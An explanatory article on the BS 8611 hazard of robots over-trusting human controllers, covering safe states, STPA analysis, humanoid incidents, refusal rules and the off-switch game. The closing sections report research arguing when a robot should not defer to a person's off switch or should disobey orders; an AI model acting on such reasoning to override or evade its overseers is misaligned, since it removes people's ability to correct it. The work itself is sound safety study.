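# Appropriate human control over robots: reaching a safe state whatever else the robot is doing

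## The requirement and its terms

Human control over a robot is a person's ability to direct, correct or stop it in time to change what it does. Engineers mostly see this ability as a protection, since somebody can step in when the machine goes wrong. Harm can also come from the person in control, who may be malicious, mistaken, absent or too slow. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's national standards body, listed this hazard in BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots. The guide called for explicit rules about who may command the robot, and for a robot that can reach a safe state whatever else it is doing.

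A home-care robot shows why this takes more than a red button. The robot is rolling along a hallway at 0.5 metres per second, with an elderly person leaning on its handle and its arm holding a cup of hot tea. A visitor who has just come through the front door calls "stop". The visitor neither owns nor uses the robot, and may have noticed a rug with a turned-up edge in its path or may simply have been alarmed by the sight of the machine. Should the robot obey, and if so, what should stopping mean while it is holding somebody up?

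### The guide and its status

In *RoboTED* and earlier posts on the same blog, Alan Winfield (2020) recalls that BSI invited him into the working group on robot ethics in 2011. The guide, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), came out on 30 April 2016 and is 28 pages long according to its catalogue record. The heading of Clause 6 changed from system design "requirements" in the draft, BSI's *15/30320088 DC*, to "recommendations" in the published guide.

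The softer word fits the document's status as a guide. According to a summary of the foreword in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, readers should not quote the guide as if it were a specification or a code of practice, and nobody can claim compliance with it. People easily forget this. Winfield himself wrote in a 2018 post that "compliance with ethical standards such as BS 8611" would support manufacturers. The maker of a care robot can honestly report only that its engineers went through the hazards in the guide, and what they did about each.

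The guide uses the method of safety engineering, in which a team identifies hazards, judges the risks and decides how to reduce them, but it counts more kinds of harm. According to Winfield and Winkle (2020) in *RoboTed*, it counts as an ethical harm whatever is likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. A potential source of such harm is an ethical hazard, and an ethical risk is the probability that the harm will follow from the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard". In the hallway, the hazard would be the robot's readiness to act on any voice. The harm might be that the person at the handle becomes afraid of the robot and stops walking with it. The risk depends on how often strangers shout at the robot and how bad it is when they do.

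A scald or a fall is a physical harm, and other standards deal with those. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers mobile servant robots and physical assistant robots, and the robot in the hallway is both. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) notes that the standard's hazards include robot motion and incorrect autonomous decisions, but no ethical hazards. In the scope statement for its 2016 guide, however, BSI treats physical hazards as implying ethical ones, because most of them also cause fear and stress, so the scald belongs in both assessments.

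### The entry on a robot's "trust"

The guide centres on a four-page table of 20 ethical hazards. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reproduces the row on human control as a sample.

| Column | Content of the 2016 entry |
|---|---|
| Ethical hazard | Inappropriate "trust" of a human by a robot |
| Ethical risk | Malign or inadequate human control |
| Mitigation | Model of appropriate human control |
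| Comment | The robot should "reach safe state with respect to any other tasks the robot is executing" |
| Verification/validation | Software verification; expert guidance |

The hazard here is that the robot trusts people too much, which is the reverse of the usual worry. When Winfield and Winkle assessed an imaginary robot teddy bear, they rated both the child's and the parents' over-trust in the robot as high risks. The drafters put the robot's "trust" in quotation marks, presumably because a robot doesn't trust as a person does. An engineer can still define over-trust as the software acting on a person's command, or relying on a person's supervision, without adequate grounds. The care robot would do this if it braked hard for anyone who shouted, or if it rolled on towards the rug because the person at the handle, who is half asleep, had not objected.

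In the risk cell, "malign" control is control by someone who wants the robot to cause harm, whether or not that person is authorised. "Inadequate" control is missing, late, uninformed or mistaken, and involves no wish to harm. A malicious visitor and a mistaken one could shout the same word, and the robot couldn't tell them apart by the sound. Strictly, both phrases describe ways harm can come about rather than risks in the guide's sense, which requires a probability. A designer who wants a risk in that sense still has to estimate how often each kind of control occurs and how bad the result is.

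The printed row states the mitigation in five words and leaves their content to the designer. A workable interpretation is that a model of appropriate human control is the robot's explicit set of rules for who may command what, under which conditions, and what the robot does when those conditions are not met. For the hallway, one such rule might let anyone present stop the wheels but let only the user and a named carer command the arm. When the robot declines a human command, the people who wrote the rules are responsible, because they decided in advance which commands it would decline. The rules are therefore consistent with the principles of robotics that a British research council's working group drafted in 2010, which make humans, never robots, the responsible agents. Clause 5 of the guide draws on those principles.

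The safe state appears in the "comment" column, next to the mitigation, so the drafters offered it as advice on carrying the mitigation out. They did not state what should trigger the move to a safe state. They most likely intended it to happen when the conditions in the robot's model fail, because a robot that no longer has an acceptable controller needs something to do next, and continuing as before is often the worst option.

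The last cell lists two checks, software verification and user validation. Software verification means checking that the software meets its written specification. For the care robot, engineers might show that the wheels always stop within a set time after the microphone registers "stop" from a permitted speaker. Validation means checking whether the specification was the right one. User validation does this with the people who will use the robot, for example by having unsteady walkers hold the handle while it stops and seeing whether they keep their balance. A robot can pass verification but fail validation if its wheels stop within the set time and the person still falls over the handle.

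User validation is absent from this entry, although it comes first among the six general methods in Clause 7. The other five are software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests (presumably against other rules, since nobody can comply with this guide). Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, report that the table's entries on human-like design and on deception both call for user validation and expert guidance. Leaving user validation out here looks like a mistake, because inspecting the software cannot show whether a frightened visitor will find the right word or whether the person at the handle can react in time. Perhaps the drafters omitted it because they saw trust in a human, unlike deception, as a matter of software. The guide does not forbid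 user trials, and a designer would do well to add them.

Clause 7 acknowledges that the precise ethical specification needed for verification may be hard to obtain, and that validation may give different results with different users. Because autonomous systems can behave unexpectedly, the drafters want assessors to examine why a robot made a decision as well as what it did. They also discuss a separate "ethical verification system" that would monitor the main controller's actions from outside.

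### The 2023 edition

BSI withdrew the 2016 guide on 27 March 2023 and replaced it the same day, after circulating a draft the previous October. According to BSI (2023), the revision updates Table 1, Clause 5 and Clause 7 to help users identify ethical risks better, and includes editorial corrections and renumbering. The intended readers now include operators and systems integrators as well as designers and managers. In its earlier proposal for the revision, BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the committee warned that the guide's mitigations may not be enough in every scenario and may need rethinking.

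Table 1 is presumably the table of hazards, and Clause 7 holds the checking methods, so the revision may have altered both the entry on trust and the list of six. BSI's public description does not include the new text, so it is unconfirmed whether the current table keeps the entry on trust, and in what words. The guide costs £232 on the shop page for BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), and a buyer of BSI's 74-page *Tracked Changes. Robots and robotic devices* (2023) could compare the editions line by line. The 2016 wording is also second-hand, taken from a trade article. The bibliography of *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the withdrawn edition.

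### Control, task and safe state

The definition of human control depends heavily on the words "in time". The visitor has control of the care robot only if the robot recognises "stop" over the household noise and reacts before its wheels reach the rug. A relative watching through a camera with a three-second delay sees the robot a metre and a half behind its current position. That relative may have no control over what happens at the rug, even with every permission the system can grant.

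A task here is a job with its own goal and proper way of ending. The care robot is running three tasks: driving along the hallway, bearing part of a person's weight, and holding a cup level. The visitor's "stop" clearly applies to the driving. It can't sensibly apply to the other two in the same sense, because a robot that stopped supporting the person and holding the cup would let the person fall and spill the tea.

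Definitions of "safe" usually start from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, on which BSI's drafters also based their design recommendations. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) explains that the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and describes harm as developing in steps, from a hazard to a hazardous situation to the harm itself. For example, hot tea is a hazard, somebody standing where it could spill creates a hazardous situation, and a scald is the harm. A robot can therefore make things safer by ending a person's exposure to a hazard, even if the hazard itself remains.

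A safe state is a condition of the robot and its surroundings in which the risk is acceptable and stays acceptable for a stated time without further action by a person. The definition includes the surroundings because the care robot itself can be free of faults while the person beside it is falling. It includes a stated time because the risk may stay acceptable only briefly. For example, if the robot has locked its brakes and the person is steady at the handle but can stand for only two minutes, and help is ten minutes away, the robot has reached a pause rather than a safe state, because someone or something must act again before the two minutes run out.

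The 2016 guide gives two standards for judging what is "acceptable". Designers should bring ethical risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. A human carer in the hallway, with one arm around the person and a cup of tea in the other hand, would also sometimes spill the tea if someone shouted. The human risk is hard to quantify, though, because nobody keeps statistics on such spills.

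### Two readings of the safe-state comment

The phrase "with respect to any other tasks" can mean two things, and they lead to different machines.

Under what could be called the priority reading, reaching the safe state takes precedence over every task. Once the robot has grounds to leave its present control, it must not wait to finish a job, however close to completion. For example, a robot taking tea to an armchair three metres away must not complete the delivery first, even if the tea is getting cold.

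Under the consequence reading, the state itself must be safe given the effects that the robot's other tasks have already caused. When the software cancels those tasks, a cup may still be in mid-air, a person may still have their weight on the handle, and the robot may still have momentum. A stationary robot is in a safe state only if the remaining effects of its tasks are also safe.

The wording suggests the reading about consequences, since "safe with respect to" something ordinarily means that the thing affects whether the state is safe. But the comment's position suggests the reading about priority, because it responds to a hazard of bad control, where the worry is that the robot will keep doing what it should have stopped. Either reading is consistent with the printed row, and a designer has good reason to adopt both.

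A robot built for priority alone halts its wheels within a tenth of a second of registering "stop". From 0.5 metres per second, that requires a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, over 2.5 centimetres. The person at the handle and the tea are still moving at walking pace. Spreading the stop evenly over one second cuts the deceleration to a tenth, which is gentler on both, but the robot travels 25 centimetres towards the rug before it stops.

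By contrast, a robot designed to consider only consequences can keep delaying, because each task supplies a sensible reason for a little more time. It has to put the cup on a table and get the person to a chair, and the chair is at the far end of the hallway. The design sets no limit on these delays. A malign controller could exploit this by giving the robot a steady supply of jobs that are awkward to interrupt, so that the precaution against harm would protect the person causing it.

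Priority determines that the robot must leave its tasks and by what deadline, and the state of each task determines how the robot leaves it and where the robot ends up. Both demands can be met only if every running task can end harmlessly before the deadline. Designers can check this before the robot enters a home. If a combination of tasks fails the check, they may have to rule it out, for instance by not letting the robot carry hot drinks while someone is leaning on it.

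## How bad or weak human control causes harm

A deadline for leaving any task the robot is doing is useful only if something starts the countdown, and the right trigger depends on how control has failed. A care robot receives no commands if its carer has fallen asleep, but it receives many valid commands if the carer wants to hurt somebody. A designer who treats these as the same failure will probably guard against only one of them.

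### Malign control

People who already have permission to control a robot can most easily make it cause harm. A relative with full rights over a care robot could order it to drive off while the person it cares for is leaning on its handle, or could park it across the bedroom door. An outsider can also take control, for instance by picking up a tablet that the carer left unlocked. An attacker can hijack the channel between the controller and the robot and send orders that appear to come from the carer, who may be pressing "stop" to no effect.

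A password on the tablet would keep out the outsider but not the relative, who knows it. Encrypting the radio link would hinder only the hijacker. The relative is the hardest case for the robot's software because the speaker, channel and wording are all legitimate, so the software can recognize the harm only from the command's likely effect.

### Inadequate control

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that helps safety engineers sort other kinds of inadequate control. Analysts draw a system as controllers, human or automatic, that send commands to a process and get feedback from it. Each controller acts on a process model, its working picture of what the process is doing. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes things that can go wrong around this loop, which include missing or wrong information, delayed feedback,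 an incorrect process model, conflicting commands, and poor communication between controllers.

Most of these can happen in the hallway:

- The controller is absent: the carer has gone out and the person at the handle is dozing.
- The controller is late, like the relative whose camera picture arrives three seconds after the event.
- The controller is uninformed. The camera shows a clear hallway because the rug is below the edge of the picture.
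- The controller is untrained, and can see the rug perfectly well but doesn't know which button stops the wheels.
- The controller is disconnected: the carer presses the right button on a tablet that has dropped off the wireless network.
- Two controllers are in conflict. The carer calls "stop" while the relative presses "forward", and neither knows what the other is doing.

A care robot receives no signal whether the carer is absent, disconnected, or watching and content, so treating silence as approval is a form of over-trust.

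Adding people doesn't reliably help. Leveson and Thomas see an advantage in letting several operators abort an operation directly, because this avoids the delay of a chain of command. But they warn that each operator may make assumptions about what the others will do. The carer in the house and the relative with the camera may each stop watching because they assume the other is doing it.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

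*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss. The handbook defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard".

The *STPA Handbook* uses an aircraft's automatic brake as its worked example. The brake controller can cause a hazard by failing to brake after landing, braking during a normal takeoff, braking too late after touchdown, or releasing the brake before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The two most basic commands that anyone can give the care robot can go wrong in the same four ways.

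| Kind of unsafe command | "Stop" | "Move" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that the situation needs | Nobody calls "stop" before the wheels reach the rug | The robot stands in the hallway and nobody sends it on, while the person at the handle tires |
| Somebody gives a harmful command | A visitor calls "stop" while the person is in mid-step, and the person falls over the handle | The carer sends the robot to the kitchen while the person is still leaning on it |
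| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The relative with the delayed camera presses "stop" after the wheels have caught the rug | The carer sends the robot off before the person has finished standing up |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The carer releases the brakes while the person is still swaying, or holds them on after the person can no longer stand | The carer lets go of the drive button with the robot halfway over a door sill, or keeps pressing it past the chair |

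A "stop" command can cause harm just as a "move" command can, depending on the context. Leveson and Thomas require every entry in a list of unsafe commands to state the context, because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. Stopping can also involve harmful movement. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. A "stop" command can be held for too long if it keeps the brakes on until somebody releases them, but not if it is a single event after which the robot may set off again by itself. The designer of the care robot has to decide which kind of stop it has before filling in that cell, which is partly why the exercise is useful.

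The table has no column for intent, but intent affects how often each outcome occurs. A well-meaning controller meets the worst-case environment only by bad luck, while a malicious one can wait for it. A malicious controller can also try again after a failed attempt, whereas a frightened visitor who shouts and sees someone stumble will presumably not shout again.

The table also omits proper commands that the robot never carries out. Control differs from obedience in STPA, so analysts don't assume that a robot will execute the commands it receives. They look for these failures in the fourth step, which matters a great deal for robots in public places because people have repeatedly tried to stop a humanoid and failed.

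### Humanoids that people could not stop in time

The best-documented case is also one of the least harmful. Early in 2026, a humanoid robot that greeted and danced for customers at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table and kept dancing. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that this happened a few weeks before a video of it spread in mid-March. An employee told The Mercury News, a local newspaper, that someone had accidentally set off a more vigorous dance. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* quotes the employee as saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space".

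eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) reports that Haidilao told NBC News the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and was following preprogrammed movements, but that staff had brought it closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) adds that the company called the robot part of a pilot set-up. Haidilao's account is compatible with the explanation that somebody picked the wrong dance, since that could have happened after staff moved the robot.

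Staff at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino struggled to stop a dancing robot. One employee grabbed it from behind while trying to get into its control app, and two more joined in, all of them ducking its arms. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which the robot kept marching on the spot while they held it. It froze in mid-dance when staff finally deactivated it, and the only damage was a few spilled sauces.

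The failure here was in the staff's access to the stop command. Somebody gave the robot a harmful "move" command, and an effective "stop" came too late because the people nearest the robot had to find it in an app while wrestling with the machine. eWeek suggests that the three didn't know how to switch the robot off, or didn't know that it had a switch. Joanna Stern, NBC's technology analyst, maintained that it must have had one. Where the switch was, and whether anyone had shown it to the staff, is unconfirmed. Haidilao's statement may well be true of the software, which apparently ran the dance that someone had selected, but it's hard to accept as a description of the staff's position, since they couldn't stop the robot in time.

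On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, north-western China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026), the robot was performing near children without clear barriers and was likely a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), citing the newspaper Shanghai Daily, reports that the boy was not seriously hurt but that his mother complained staff were slow to react. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

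Nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. The AI Incident Database lists teleoperation among the kinds of system allegedly involved, which leaves open whether a remote operator triggered the kick or it was part of a stored routine. In either case, the show lacked a supervisor who could see the boy and halt it before he came within reach. A roundhouse kick probably takes less than a second, so a person who reacts once the leg is moving cannot change the result. The time to stop the robot was when the boy stepped into range, and with a barrier nobody would have needed to notice him. Some commentators have since called for buffer zones at robot shows.

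A similar demonstration did much more harm. At the Xiangyang Science and Technology Museum in Hubei province, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four teeth, according to *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. The source is an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with a summary written by software. It doesn't give the date of the kick or mention who, if anyone, was supervising the robot. It is therefore uncertain which link failed, though the resemblance to the Xinjiang case suggests it was the same one.

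NDTV (2026) describes a humanoid robot that reportedly lost its remote-control connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. It fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to restrain it and could not immediately power it down. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction. Both accounts rely on a video that was circulating on social media by 20 August, and neither names the maker or includes a statement from the maker or the organisers, so the lost connection remains unconfirmed.

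If the connection did fail, something else went wrong after it. A robot that depends on a remote should treat loss of the signal as a stop command. The thrashing suggests that this robot either had no such rule or had one that led to behaviour that made no sense for a machine lying on its back.

But perhaps the robot fell first, and the software kept making movements meant for a standing robot. Something similar seems to have happened at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, where a humanoid tripped, fell and then threw kung-fu kicks at the performers around it, according to NDTV. If the fall did come first in Beijing, the radio link there may have been working. Under either explanation, the engineers lacked a stop that worked immediately.

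The fall of a Tesla Optimus humanoid in Miami in December 2025 is the most doubtful of these cases. The robot was handing out water bottles at an event called Autonomy Visualized when it knocked some off the desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers thought the robot was copying a remote operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Tesla did not immediately reply to the reporter's questions.

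The guess is reasonable, because people had apparently controlled some of the Optimus robots at a Tesla event in 2024, and the company has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and headsets. But Elon Musk has denied that anyone was operating the robot in some other demonstrations, and a gesture in a video is weak evidence.

If an operator did take off a headset, the failure was in how the operator disconnected from the robot. The operator had finished controlling it, but the robot was still copying the operator's arms. The roughly human-sized machine therefore copied a gesture that wasn't meant as a command, and nothing kept it upright afterwards. If there was no operator, the robot just lost its balance, and we can learn little about human control from the case.

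### Takeovers by security researchers

Nobody involved in these incidents is known to have wanted harm. The evidence on malign control comes from researchers who attack robots to find their weaknesses. In an early and well-known example from 2015, Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that an attacker could take over a remotely operated surgical robot.

More recent robots are vulnerable too. At the IROS 2026 robotics conference, researchers demonstrated a compromised robot that attacked a stand-in for a human hand with a knife. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports that the attack succeeded almost every time across several robot models, and that the robots' main programming looked normal in security checks. This is a journalist's short summary, so the success rate deserves some caution until other groups repeat the work.

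The result matters for classifying malign control because the compromise was inside the robot. The rightful user could have the controls and an intact connection, and still not control the arm. A designer who thinks of hijacking only as interference with the radio link would miss this possibility.

These laboratory demonstrations show that a takeover is possible, but not how many people would attempt one against a care robot or how many would succeed outside a laboratory.

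### Abuse of the stop function

An attacker can cause harm with the stop function alone, without taking over the robot. Because anyone present can stop the care robot's wheels, a visitor can prevent a fall, but a hostile neighbour or a bored grandchild can also keep the robot from moving by calling "stop" each time it sets off. The person who depends on the robot may then not reach the toilet in time, or may get the evening's tablets hours late. After a week of this, they might well stop using the robot, which is a psychological harm of the kind BS 8611 covers.

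The harm from an unwanted stop depends on what the robot was doing. If a prankster halts a cleaning robot, the floor stays dirty. If someone halts a telerobot halfway through an operation, the patient is left with an open wound. A machine that compresses the chest of a patient in cardiac arrest keeps the patient alive by moving, so stopping it for long could kill the patient.

Making a robot stop whenever it loses its connection has the same weakness, because anyone who can interrupt the signal can stop the robot. That is still usually better than what happened in Beijing, at least for a robot that nobody depends on from minute to minute.

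Making the stop harder to use is often a bad way to prevent abuse. A passcode would thwart the bored grandchild, but it would also have delayed the restaurant staff in Cupertino in stopping their robot. For most household robots, failing to stop when needed is likely to be worse than being stopped maliciously, though this is a judgement about typical tasks and could easily reverse for a surgical robot. Designers can also reduce what an abuser gains by making stops safer for people. A grandchild who calls "stop" does much less harm if the robot slows gently and keeps supporting the person holding the handle.

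### Why the incidents do not give a rate

All of this evidence comes from a handful of cases. Most became known because a video went viral, so an incident rate calculated from them would be worthless. *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026) cites an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. Dividing the six humanoid incidents above by 40,000 gives about one in 6,700, but that figure doesn't show how often humanoids cause harm.

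The six incidents are those that somebody recorded, posted or reported, and that journalists or database editors then picked up. Robot shows attract cameras, so their spectacular faults are probably over-represented, while a bruise in a warehouse or a private home may never become public. The 40,000 is also a poor denominator, because it is the number of robots shipped, not the hours they spend near people. Some of those robots may not be in use yet, and at least one of the six incidents happened before any of them shipped. It is therefore unclear whether the true rate of injury is higher or lower than the videos suggest.

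Incident databases can't show how often weak control causes harm, because they record harm but not how many robots operated without incident. To show this, injury statistics would need to include hours of exposure and separate cases where a robot hit someone because control failed from those where a part broke.

The definition of an unsafe control action doesn't include how often it happens, so one good account of staff who couldn't find the stop control is enough to put that failure on a list of hazards. An ethical risk also requires a probability. To estimate it, a manufacturer would need to log the hours its robots spend near people, every stop command anyone gives, and how long the robot takes to respond.

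## Which human commands a robot should obey

A care robot can't tell a malicious order from a mistaken one, so its model of appropriate human control has to depend on who is speaking, what their role allows them to order, whether they can see and judge the situation, and whether the order is permissible. In 2015, a person talked a small humanoid robot into walking off the edge of an office desk, even though its programmers had written several of these rules in logic.

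### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, used the linguists' idea of felicity conditions, the circumstances that must hold before somebody can properly accept a request. They proposed five for a robot that receives an order to do X:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do X.
3. Goal priority and timing: it can do X right now.
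4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do X for this speaker.
5. Normative permissibility: doing X violates no normative principle.

Robots could already decline orders that they didn't understand or couldn't carry out. The last two conditions are the ones that bear on bad control, and the programmers joined them in a single rule, in which α is the robot and φ is the goal:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

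The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and not permitted to leave it undone. Its obligations depend on the role of the person giving the order. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue any goal except those on a reserved list, and an administrator can order the reserved ones too. In the care robot's home, the user might be a supervisor and the carer an administrator, and changes to the speed limit might be on the reserved list. The robot may refuse any goal that could harm any agent, including itself.

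"Possibly" sets a very low threshold. Hot tea can scald, so a care robot that applied the rule literally could decline to serve any. The role rules are also too strict in one respect, because the visitor in the hallway has no role and the robot would not have to respond to the visitor's "stop".

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer account, with three examples of robots that get social roles wrong. A robot follows a stranger who says "please follow me" in the street. A care-home robot follows a resident to her room when it should have stayed in the common area. A contractor asks for one more floor plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The second example is the most instructive, because the resident has a real claim on the robot's help but her order is outside its duties at that moment. A list of authorised people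 would not have prevented this mistake, because the robot also needs to know what each person may order and when.

### The promise at the table edge

The 2015 system checks in four stages whether an utterance is an order to the robot, whether the robot knows how to carry it out, whether the rule above lets the robot adopt the goal, and whether the goal fails once the robot tries. If the order fails at any stage after the first, the system gives the speaker an explanation specific to that stage.

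In the demonstration, a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall, sits and stands on command. A person then tells it to walk forward. Its sonar finds no surface ahead, so the goal fails, and the robot replies that it cannot do that because there is no support. It now stores the lack of support as a belief, so when the person repeats the order, the robot rejects it one stage earlier, as unsafe. The person says "I will catch you". The robot says "Okay", and when told again to walk forward, it walks off the table into the person's arms.

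Under the programmers' rule about harm, moving a metre with no support ahead might harm the robot unless the robot knew of a reason why it would not, and the person's promise counted as a reason. The robot correctly detected the danger, then disregarded it because of one person's promise, without checking whether that person's hands were anywhere near the table. BS 8611 lists this kind of inappropriate trust as a hazard.

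*Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, published in Scientific American, calls the robot "credulous" and acknowledges that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The same trick would be far worse in the hallway, where a relative could say "I've got her" and order the care robot to drive off while the person is still leaning on it.

A robot can often check a person's assurance before acting on it. If a relative says they have taken a person's weight, a force sensor in the robot's handle will show whether the load has gone. If no sensor can confirm the assurance, the robot should act on it only when the speaker is reliable enough for the harm at stake. A friendly voice may be enough if a mistake would only mean repairing a dropped Nao robot.

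The demonstration also exposes a gap in the five conditions. They cover the robot's knowledge, the robot's abilities and the speaker's role, but none of them covers whether the speaker can see what is going on. The relative with the three-second camera delay would pass all five. A model for the care robot therefore needs an additional check, and it also needs a response to each failure. One possible version looks like this:

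| Check | Example rule for the care robot | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | Match the voice or device to the user, the carer or the relative | Treat the speaker as a visitor, who may only say "stop" |
| What may this role order? | The user may send the robot anywhere in the home; only the carer may change its speed limit | Decline, and tell the speaker who can give the order |
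| Can this person see and judge the situation? | Accept remote driving only if the picture is less than half a second old | Stay put, and ask someone in the room |
| Is the order permissible? | Never drive off while the handle is carrying weight | Decline, and offer something the robot can do |
| Do the answers still hold? | Repeat the checks when the load on the handle changes or somebody new comes close | Leave the task and go to a safe state |

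### How the robot should refuse

A refusal that offends people may lead them to stop using the robot, and they may not notice one that is too soft. Briggs and colleagues tested the wording of refusals with 58 people, who watched videos of a robot teaching two people a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. The robot answered with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or an outright rebuke. Viewers found the harshness about right only when it matched the seriousness of the request. They liked the robot clearly less only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint, so a robot in doubt should probably choose the milder wording.

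They expect short, direct refusals to work best when time is tight or somebody could get hurt, though they have not tested this. That seems right for a hallway, where "I can't move, she's holding on" takes about two seconds to say and gives the carer the reason.

Offering an alternative seems to help as well. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulated environment in which a robot can comply, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or propose something else. They based the simulation's model of human trust on people's ratings of short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the robot offers to fetch a dolly instead. People rated this constructive style of refusal the safest and most trustworthy.

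The evidence on asking clarifying questions is mixed. Kuzmenko and Shvai assume in their simulation that each question halves the noise in the robot's estimate of the risk. Briggs and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot risked being a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders when it asked for clarification of an improper order instead of rejecting it. The two are compatible if the robot asks when an order is unclear and declines when it is clearly wrong.

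A robot also has to refuse through its movements. *HazardArena* (2026), a test environment for robots that turn images and instructions directly into movement, generates training examples in which the arm starts the harmless part of a task, approaches the objects and then returns to a safe home position. This is sensible for an empty gripper over a bench, but an arm holding a full cup above somebody's lap would need to return more carefully.

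### When deferring to a person pays

Rules about roles don't settle how far a robot should defer to someone who has the right role but may be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple game. The robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain how good a particular action would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

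Suppose that an action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and staying off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who never errs, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss.

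Now suppose that the person chooses wrongly at a rate e, in either direction. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

The value of waiting reaches zero at an error rate of e = 3/7, or about 43%. Above that rate, the robot does better to stay off. If the person always chooses wrongly, waiting is worth −8, which is worse than acting without supervision. Hardly anybody would choose wrongly every time by accident, because that requires knowing the right answer, so the −8 is best read as the value of deferring to a malicious controller.

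The paper models a "noisily rational" person, who errs less when more is at stake. This person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. With β = 10, the person allows the good action in the example 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.4. If the person made as many mistakes overall (21%) but spread them evenly, waiting would be worth about 3.1. The formula doesn't cover malice, because even a very large β only brings the person's choices close to a coin toss, which would make waiting worth −1. A more general result in the paper does cover it. The robot should never defer to a person who is on average more likely to press the switch the better the action is, at least when the robot's belief about the action follows a bell curve.

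*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. This criticism is fair, because tired carers presumably make serious mistakes as well as trivial ones. A designer who assumes otherwise will overestimate the value of supervision.

Deferring can also be wrong because the robot has little to learn from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Suppose driving on gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 20 with probability 0.01, while stopping is worth 0. Driving on is then worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the probability that the passenger is wrong, so deferring is better only if the passenger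 is wrong less than 2% of the time. Overstating the robot's uncertainty doesn't solve this, because their paper shows that a robot with too much uncertainty is easy to correct but does less good.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a longer interaction, in which a person gives a series of orders and the robot learns from them what the person values. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person's own judgement. A robot that instead acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying.

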